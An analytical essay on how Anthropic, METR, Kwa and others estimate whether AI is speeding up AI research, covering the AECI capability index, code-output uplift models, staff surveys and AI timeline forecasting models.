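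Anthropic found that people can overrate AI's part in research. In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major piece of research. When Anthropic investigated, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. These findings are a good reason to check enthusiastic reports, but they are one-sided, as Anthropic partly concedes, because the company followed up claims of large contributions and did not look in the same way for contributions that nobody had noticed.

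In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes the jump more simply to Mythos Preview's greater size. Larger models normally need more computing power to train, and the policy excludes gains from extra computing power. If he is correct, Anthropic's verdict would be right, but human research would account for less of the jump. Both explanations can be partly true.

Anterola and colleagues suggest ways to find out what caused the break. If the computing power used for training or experiments jumped at the same time as the scores, that could explain it. If scores on benchmarks of AI research skill were also rising much faster than before, AI would become a more plausible cause. The first test needs data that companies seldom publish. The second would show only that AI had become capable of helping, not how much its developers used it.

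Anthropic's other reason is that the slope reflects past work. Anything that sped up the development of Mythos Preview happened before the model was finished, so any help from AI must have come from its predecessors. The model's own effect on progress would appear only in later models.

The logic is sound but not very reassuring. If earlier, weaker models had already doubled the rate of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold before Mythos Preview existed, and a stronger model would presumably speed up progress further. Anterola and colleagues make this point about their own threshold, which is also based on past progress. They expect the rate to be higher after a model arrives than before, so they regard such a threshold as a minimum.

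An outside test of an early version of Mythos Preview gave some reason to expect it to help more than earlier models. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, build and test what the model found. The project's clear goal and quick feedback made it unusually easy for an AI to work on, but the model also had much less time than it needed.

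The most important factor in the company's verdict, ahead of the slope ratio, was that staff used Mythos Preview every day and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic describes this as a qualitative judgement by the officer responsible for its safety policy, and says that its basis is hard to set out. It thinks a model without such broad ability is unlikely to speed up research dramatically, unless the model has extraordinary specialised skills that staff would notice. That may well be correct, but the new indicator was ambiguous, so the verdict depended on a judgement that outsiders could not check.

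### An outside test against a fivefold threshold

Anterola and colleagues applied their proposed threshold, five times the trend rate for at least three months, to the same data. They calculated the rate by dividing the points gained since an earlier model by the time between the two releases. For Mythos Preview, they read the AECI scores off Anthropic's graph, so the figures are approximate.

Mythos Preview scored about 161. Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days earlier, so to cover three months the comparison starts from Opus 4.5, which scored about 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the rise from Claude 3 Opus, at 122, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138, which took 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The recent rate is 2.66 times the baseline. Starting from Opus 4.6, which scored about 152, gives 53.9 points a year and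 a ratio of 3.29.

The table adds three illustrations, none of which is an estimate by Anterola and colleagues.

| Calculation | Points gained | Days | Baseline, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 16.4 | 2.66 |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 16.4 | 3.29 |
| Illustration: lower baseline | 16 | 134 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Illustration: error of 3 points on each score | 11.8 to 20.2 | 134 | 16.4 | 2.0 to 3.4 |
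| Illustration: earlier end date | 16 | 92 | 16.4 | 3.9 |

Anthropic got the lower baseline of 13.6 points a year by fitting a line to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. This line uses more of the data than a line between two models, but it also covers 2025 and early 2026, when AI may already have been helping.

The fourth row assumes that the scores of Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview could each be wrong by 3 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)). Three points is a little less than the ranges Anthropic later published for its best models, but the errors may partly cancel because both models took many of the same tests. If the two baseline scores are equally uncertain, the ratio could range from about 1.8 to 3.9.

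In the last row, the interval ends on February 24, when Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues would ideally use such internal dates. But this row exaggerates the ratio, because staff presumably also used Opus 4.5 before its release.

Making one or two of these changes leaves the ratio below 5. Only all three at once, with the error at its upper end, raise it above 5, to 5.9. On the central figures, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to reach a ratio of 5. The conclusion that it did not cross a fivefold threshold is therefore fairly secure, although the inputs are rough. The same data cannot show whether the rate of progress had doubled. Most of these ratios are above 2, but the ranges that allow for error start at 2 or just below it, and none of the ratios measures how much of the rise AI caused.

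Anterola and colleagues are reassured by Ho and colleagues' finding that the slope of the index barely depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic, however, names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Both can be right, because a trend fitted to many models over several years is much more stable than the newest model's score.

### What later models did to the trend

Later models' lead above the old trend line should have kept growing if Mythos Preview marked the start of faster progress, and stayed constant if it was a single jump.

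Opus 4.7 appeared nine days later and scored only 1.0 point above the old trend. Because Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller class of model, thezvi took its score as support for the view that size explained the jump. The score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, since staff had been using that model for less than two months. On a reduced set of eleven benchmarks, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, compared with Anthropic's figures of 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Neither Opus model set a record, so neither affected the slope ratio.

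Mythos 5 provided a better test in June. Anthropic also released it to the public, with extra safeguards, as Fable 5. The table gives its score and those of the leading models on either side of it. Anthropic refits the whole index each time, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| Model | AECI | 95% range | Distance below and above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, re-scored in June | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | 2.7 and 3.9 |
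| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 4.0 and 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 4.1 and 5.2 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 3.8 and 7.0 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that the trend had only shifted up, and that this was inconsistent with self-reinforcing acceleration. The point estimates fit that conclusion, since a gain of 2.4 points in the 63 days between the two releases is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate.

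The word "inconsistent" is too strong, because two months is too short for this index to distinguish a doubled rate of progress from an ordinary one. If the rate had doubled, the gain over those 63 days would have been 4.7 points, only 2.3 more than Anthropic measured, and each score is uncertain by more than that. The estimate for Mythos Preview had fallen by about two points since April, although the model had not changed.

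METR's tests of Mythos 5 pointed in the same direction as the index but were no more decisive. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Anthropic quotes METR as finding the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Opus 5 had nominally the highest score yet and was the first Opus model to land above the old trend. If size alone had lifted the Mythos models, a model from the smaller class should not have joined them. The research advances behind Mythos Preview may have reached the Opus line, or progress may really have quickened. Anthropic did not see a further change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive". It also left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it considered the model's lead over Mythos 5 too small to count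 as a record. The lead was less than a point, but a rule about records is hard to apply when the uncertainty is several times larger than the gaps between models.

Mythos 5.1, which came after Anthropic's August risk report, was level with Opus 5. Anthropic placed it on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview. The point estimates suggest that progress had, if anything, slowed. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.7 points above Mythos 5, whereas at the old rate the index would have gained about two points between early June and the start of August alone.

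The slowdown may be an artefact of the benchmarks. The range for Mythos 5.1 reaches 7.0 points above the estimate and only 3.8 below it, as one would expect if too few tests were hard enough to measure the model's full capability. In that case the index would also miss an acceleration. Anthropic recalled in the same system card that it had reported "early signs of potential acceleration" in August, even though AECI showed none.

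The higher level lasted up to Mythos 5.1, but AECI gave no good evidence that the steeper slope did. METR's October estimate of about a doubling suggests a faster pace, but its range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold, as the April range did.

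## Estimating research speed-up from code output and staff surveys

Faster research shows up in a capability index only after it has produced a new model. A company can estimate the speed-up earlier by working out how much more its staff produce with AI, and then how much that extra output speeds up AI progress. For the first step, *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as they did before AI agents could write it.

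Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, started running code as well as suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company also gave two different baselines for the figure, 2024 and 2021–2025. If the baseline includes 2025, when output was already rising, the increase since 2024 is larger than eightfold.

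### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa used this figure in his estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic. He treats research as the product of two inputs, code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. Economists call a formula that links inputs to output a production function. The simplest one for this purpose, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

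where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the amount of code rises M-fold and the amount of other work stays the same, researcher uplift is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

To get this number, Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025 and that AI speeds up only coding. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, and that they spent half of it coding before AI.

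He chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The choice matters a good deal, since the same formula gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding and 3.5 if they spent 60%.

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. Kwa relaxed this with a more general function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. A low σ means that extra code is of little use without more of the other work, and a high σ means that one can largely replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. If g is the number of times faster an hour of coding goes with AI, then

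U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8, so the two equations determine both g and U for any chosen σ. For instance, when σ is 2 and β is 0.5, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes g² = 8U, which gives g = 4.8 and U = 2.91.

| σ | Coding speed-up, g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift, U |
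|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects offset each other. When σ is low, researchers move their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires AI to make each hour of coding far more productive. A modest hourly speed-up is enough when σ is high, because they spend most of their time coding. Kwa rules out values of σ below 0.5 because he doubts that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time on it.

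The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. Close to σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of uplift is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2. This expression is zero when M = e², or about 7.39, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If the true increase in code were 4.4-fold, moving σ from 0.5 to 2 would change uplift from about 2.2 to just under 2. That is still a small change, but it would cross 2, a round number that people care about.

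### Uneven, wordy and barely useful code

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa therefore built a version that splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and treats them as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. He assumed that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to spend half their coding time on low-stakes code, AI must make that half 22.6 times faster and the rest 2.8 times faster to account for the eightfold total, which gives an uplift of 2.49. As the low-stakes share rises from 30% to 90%, uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33.

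AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa's best evidence came from ten developers in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (95% range 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa calls this estimate sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the model with uneven speed-ups then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. The evidence is thin, but this correction alone removes most of the margin above 2.

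Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent rise in code per person. Output was already 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters without the models becoming noticeably wordier. Even if the whole increase up to the end of 2025 was padding, the growth since then would be 3.2-fold, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8. Kwa admits that the padding could be getting worse, because researchers who no longer have time to read the code may not notice it.

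Some of the extra code is for new tasks that are hardly worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. People may also code more than they should because coding has become fun. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who thinks Kwa relied too heavily on one metric, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very low value. By his rough estimate, that leaves about 2.5 times as much real code, which is an uplift of only 1.6.

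A reader of Kwa's note raised the separate concern that a team can test more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but still finds good ones about as often as before. In that case even excellent code would add less to research than the formula implies.

The figure of 8 is also an average over contributors, although Anthropic describes it as the output of a typical engineer. If half the contributors produced twice as much code as before and the other half 14 times as much, the average would still be 8, but the average uplift would be 2.6 instead of 2.83 because uplift rises more slowly than code output.

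Other errors would make the estimate too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2. That seems fair given the evidence, although the problems he lists could easily occur together.

### From uplift to progress

Kwa calculates research speed by raising uplift to the power of 0.55, Redwood Research's exponent on labour, and compares the result directly with Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. An uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and a doubling needs an uplift of about 3.5.

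Anthropic reached a very different answer in April. Its staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, which is above 3.5, but the company estimated that doubling progress would require an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what staff reported.

The disagreement is easier to see as a difference in exponents. If progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power, and an uplift of 40 doubles progress, that power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. This figure is derived from Anthropic's published statement, which cited the company's "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output" but did not publish them. The table also includes Redwood Research's low and high exponents, 0.3 and 0.7.

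| Researcher uplift | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.83 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The same survey result, an uplift of 4, therefore means progress is 2.1 times as fast if the exponent is 0.55, which crosses Anthropic's threshold, but 1.3 times as fast if the exponent is 0.19, which is well below it. Forecasters face the same difficulty, because their timeline models also need a value for how much extra labour speeds up research.

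The two exponents may differ more than the beliefs behind them, because Kwa defines uplift as the equivalent of every researcher working faster at everything, whereas Anthropic's system card refers to productivity on individual tasks. If Anthropic's 4 and 40 apply only to coding, and coding is half the job, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives researcher uplifts of 2 and 6.3. The exponent at which an uplift of 6.3 doubles progress is then 0.38, about halfway to Redwood's figure. The conclusion does not change, since an uplift of 2 with that exponent still speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3.

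Progress may also not follow a fixed power of labour. If computing power and labour are poor substitutes, each doubling of labour speeds up progress by a smaller factor than the last. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and an initial labour weight of 0.51, close to Redwood's 0.55, an uplift of 40 doubles progress, while an uplift of 4 multiplies it by only 1.6. Anthropic and Redwood Research could therefore agree about the effect of slightly more labour and still disagree by a factor of ten about how much uplift is needed to double progress.

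Kwa leaves out Redwood's second step, which applies the speed-up only to algorithmic progress. Including it lowers the multiplier for an uplift of 4 from 2.1 to about 1.75, and raises the uplift needed to double progress from 3.5 to 5.3. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, so the step probably belongs in the comparison. The conclusion still depends on the exponent, because even with this step, an uplift of 4 doubles progress if the exponent is at least 0.66, which is within Redwood's plausible range.

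None of these multipliers includes growth in computing power, which the threshold excludes by design. Kwa points out that if a company's computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift rose to 3.5, research would be about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution was enough to double its speed.

### What staff surveys can measure

The survey figure of 4 is also unreliable, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. Developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. If both percentages refer to the time taken, developers believed tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when the true figure was 1.2, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5.

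If Anthropic's survey had an error of that size, correcting it would reduce the survey's figure from 4 to 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate from code. At an exponent of 0.55, the estimated speed of research would fall from 2.1 to 1.7 times normal. This correction is only illustrative, because Kwa thinks inexperience with AI partly explains the developers' mistake, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience.

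A newer trial would give stronger evidence, but METR found that it could no longer run one because, by 2026, AI had become so useful that developers did not want to work without it. METR's survey respondents estimated their uplift at around 2, and there was no experiment to check their estimates against.

Letting developers choose the tasks would not solve this. Suppose that AI makes half of their tasks four times faster and does nothing for the other half. If each task takes an hour without AI, two hours of work now take an hour and a quarter, an overall speed-up of 1.6. If developers keep the first half out of a trial because they might have to do those tasks without AI, the trial will show no speed-up. This bias could get worse as AI becomes more useful.

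Anthropic's March 2026 poll avoided some of the difficulties by asking 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude extra work of little value. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings. A larger sample would not remove any bias that respondents share.

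A month earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave much lower figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. Sixteen staff reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (an uplift of 2). With an exponent of 0.55, the ends of that range correspond to research speeds of 1.2 and 3.1. The better model may explain some of the rise in the median from 2 to 4, but the two polls asked different people, so it is hard to say how much.

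The more important question in the February survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant put the probability above 50%, and relied heavily on this result to call the risk from automated research very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the report's conclusion but found that the evidence did not establish it. The lowest answer in the staff survey was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening that their answers would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

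Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the people whose answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but one of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

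The April survey on Mythos Preview shows how much the follow-up matters. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, but this time it did not follow up. If the groups do not overlap, five of 18 people thought a replacement was near, compared with five of 16 before the follow-up in February. The question got nearly the same raw answer for two models of very different ability, so it is not much use as an indicator.

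METR also made the more basic objection that replacing an entry-level researcher and doubling the rate of progress are different events, and that either could come first. For example, AI could take over all the coding, experiments and analysis while people kept control of the research direction. Progress might then be far faster even though AI had not replaced the researchers.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or a blank where people could write any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access participants had to the model and for how long. These changes would help the surveys capture uncertainty more accurately, but they would not make staff better at judging their own speed.

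### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to a report carried by Webull. The company rated the risk from automated research low, up from very low in February's report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

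In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes one of the replacements, a test called CoBench that measures the share of problems previously solved by Anthropic staff that a model can trace to their root cause. Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%, even though the test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Because similar models can differ this much, the 22-point gap between Model 2 and the 85% estimate cannot be converted into a particular number of months.

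Anthropic also said in August that it regards a doubling in the pace of progress as a possible early warning, and that its concern is much faster growth. It suggested an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in the company's earlier example, that would fit between a little over three and about ten and a half years of progress into one. The lower rate is not far above the warning level. If the pace of progress doubled every year, a company would go from twice the normal rate to the lower rate in about eight months.

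In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate of about a doubling the same week, and Mowshowitz reports that METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR cautioned that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

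In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Then, on November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

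METR's estimate also allows a rough check on the disputed exponent. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for between half and all of the extra speed, progress without AI would be 1 to 1.5 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied it by between 1.33 and 2. If researcher uplift is between 2.5 and 4, the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.76. Allowing for METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 would widen the interval further. The best outside assessment so far is therefore compatible with almost every exponent in dispute. Anthropic's verdict changed between August and November, but the published evidence does not show that anyone had measured this parameter better.

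### Measurements that would narrow the estimate

Kwa suggests measuring how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is close to 1; the earlier table gives the values of σ for other shares. This measurement would improve the model more than the uplift estimate, which hardly depends on σ when code output has risen eightfold. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI would help the estimate more, since raising the assumed pre-AI coding share from a third to 60% raises uplift from 2 to 3.5.

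He also wants AI companies to measure code by something better than its length. They could take a random sample of merged changes and ask engineers how much code a person would have written for the same purpose, and whether anyone would have bothered to write it. The answers would account for both wordy code and barely useful code, although they would still be judgements.

METR recommends tracking algorithmic efficiency over time, as well as spending on each input to AI research. Faster research should raise algorithmic efficiency, so measuring it provides a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. However, a rise in efficiency does not show that AI caused it, because a company with more computing power for experiments may improve its algorithms faster with no help from AI.

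Spending data could help estimate labour's exponent. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a company that divides its research budget optimally spends a share on labour equal to that exponent. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing power for experiments would have an exponent of 0.2, close to the one implied by Anthropic's statement. Equal spending would imply 0.5. The share of research spending that goes on capital, one of the indicators that Chan and colleagues propose, is therefore more useful here than another count of lines of code. This inference assumes that companies divide their budgets optimally, but those that have to wait for chips cannot divide them freely.

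An experiment would be more convincing. A company could double the computing power of randomly chosen research teams for a few months and compare how quickly they and the other teams reach similar goals. If the exponents on labour and computing power add up to one, doubling the computing power should make the work about 1.4 times as fast when labour's exponent is 0.55, and 1.75 times as fast when it is 0.19. These results differ enough that even a fairly noisy trial might distinguish them. The experiment would not require anybody to work without AI, as METR's abandoned design did.

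## Two timeline models and the parameters that drive them

A company that knows how much AI speeds up its research still has to estimate when AI will be able to do that research without people. Timeline models use current measurements to estimate that date, and therefore the company's lead time. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters. Kwa found it very complex and far too sensitive to one parameter. In about 15 hours, he built an eight-parameter alternative, presented in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026).

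### From task length to automated research

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI system can handle. METR times skilled people on software tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the model's authors, the host put the latest figure at about 14 hours. The AI Futures Model uses the shorter horizon at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. It gets from there to a date in five steps:

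1. The authors plot the horizon against effective compute instead of calendar time, because progress depends on what companies put in. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes a similar approach. In its model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so if computing power grew half as fast, each doubling would take twice as long.
2. They choose the horizon at which an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone they call Automated Coder. Extending the trend to that horizon gives the effective compute required.
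3. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It has to match the authors' estimate of today's coding uplift and reach 100% at Automated Coder.
4. Coding labour, human and AI, combines with computing power to determine how many experiments the company can run. Multiplying this by "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gives research effort.
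5. Research effort makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute. AI can then do more of the coding, and the loop returns to step 3.

Once AI does all the coding, research taste matters most. The next milestone is an AI with the taste of the best human researcher, which would make human researchers obsolete. What happens afterwards depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. At the median settings it does not, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

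### The eight-parameter model

Kwa leaves out both time horizon and research taste. His model predicts f, the share of all AI research tasks that AI can do, directly from effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

Here C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation follows capability. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so L researchers do as much as L/(1 − f) researchers would without AI. Software efficiency then improves at the rate

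(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

More automation produces more research, which raises S and so allows more automation. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as S grows. After S has grown a hundredfold, keeping the same percentage growth takes four times the original research input if β is 0.3, and a hundred times if β is 1.

This loop is weaker than it looks, because α is small. With α at 0.2, automating 99% of the work multiplies labour by 100 but makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Kwa's range for α is roughly 0.1 to 0.35, well below Redwood Research's 0.55, because α applies to adding researchers who work in parallel, while 0.55 applies to the same researchers working faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* calls the diminishing returns to parallel work "stepping on toes". The AI Futures Model assumes that four times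 as many coders are worth about the same as the original coders working twice as fast. On that assumption, 0.55 converts to an α of 0.275, which is within Kwa's range.

The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa never lets automation reach 100%, which he considers a conservative assumption.

### Where the values come from

AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two lead authors, set their own parameter values. Kwa describes his as "basically educated guesses", based on other models and on asking around.

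| Parameter | AI Futures Model, December 2025 | METR model, February 2026 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | Horizon doubles every 5.5 months | Software efficiency grows fivefold a year | METR's measured trend plus judgement; educated guess |
| Shape of growth | About 90% probability that doublings get easier | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 | Judgement |
| Level required | Horizon of 3 years (Kokotajlo) or about 125 years (Lifland) | 99% of tasks | Judgement; choice of milestone |
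| Present uplift | 1.8 | 1.33 to 2 | Judgement, informed by surveys and trials |
| Returns to research effort | Doublings 20% longer each time; 38% chance that they get shorter | β between 0.3 and 1 | Partly how fast AI overtook people at other skills; educated guess |

An uplift of 1.8 means that AI helps as much as having 1.8 times as many coders, which would help less than making every coder 1.8 times as fast.

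Lifland told AXRP that he estimated the shape of growth by first writing down how hard various jumps in task length seemed to him, without checking what they would imply for the parameter. He thinks, for example, that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. He then fitted a simple function to these intuitions, giving a little weight to how well it matched past data. He expects doublings to get easier because an AI better than any human at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches.

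### Why the shape of growth matters so much

Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes r times as long as the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The total is n × T when r is 1 and can never exceed T / (1 − r) when r is below 1, however many doublings are needed. The table shows the resulting waiting times, assuming that the horizon starts at half an hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the inputs to AI progress keep growing at their present rate.

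| r | Years to a 3-year horizon | Years to a 125-year horizon | Years to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 8.7 | Never |
| 1.05 | 8.6 | 13.9 | Never |

The effect of a small change in r compounds with each doubling. If r is 0.99, the second doubling is only 1% shorter than the first, but the nineteenth is 17% shorter. The value of r also determines how much the other guesses matter. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about the required horizon by a factor of 40, which makes a difference of about six months if r is 0.9 and two and a half years if r is 1.

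Both models assume that growth in computing power and staff will slow around 2030, which makes the gap much wider. If the trend continues at its present pace from the start of 2026 until 2030 and at a third of that pace afterward, AI with r at 0.9 reaches the 125-year horizon in late 2029, just before the slowdown. With r at 1, 4.7 years' worth of progress remains in 2030 and takes 14 years at the slower pace, so the date moves to 2044. AI also starts helping with research earlier when the trend is fast.

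The full model behaves the same way. Kwa reports that changing this one factor could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. Under Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a plain exponential delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. Lifland himself says the method's two biggest limitations are that this shape is difficult to set and that people disagree wildly about the horizon required.

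Kwa's model has no such cliff. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time needed to go from 50% to 99% automation is proportional to 1/v. That step takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and about a 240-million-fold increase if it is 4.2. Effective compute is growing about 13-fold a year in the model (5 × 2.6), so at that pace these increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β delay the median date most, and he found that both would have to be high to push it past 2036.

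### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The forecasting model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 had already relied on this growth factor. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined its code and found that each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling took 10% less time than the last. The 10% was a single value with no uncertainty range, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. The starting horizon was also fixed, at 15 minutes in every simulation, even though METR's graph had error bars.

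titotal also objected to the choice of curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would get there just as soon. To show how little the data constrained the choice, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements. They fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

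When run backwards, the equations also implied that help from AI had made AI progress 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated the speedup at 3% to 30%.

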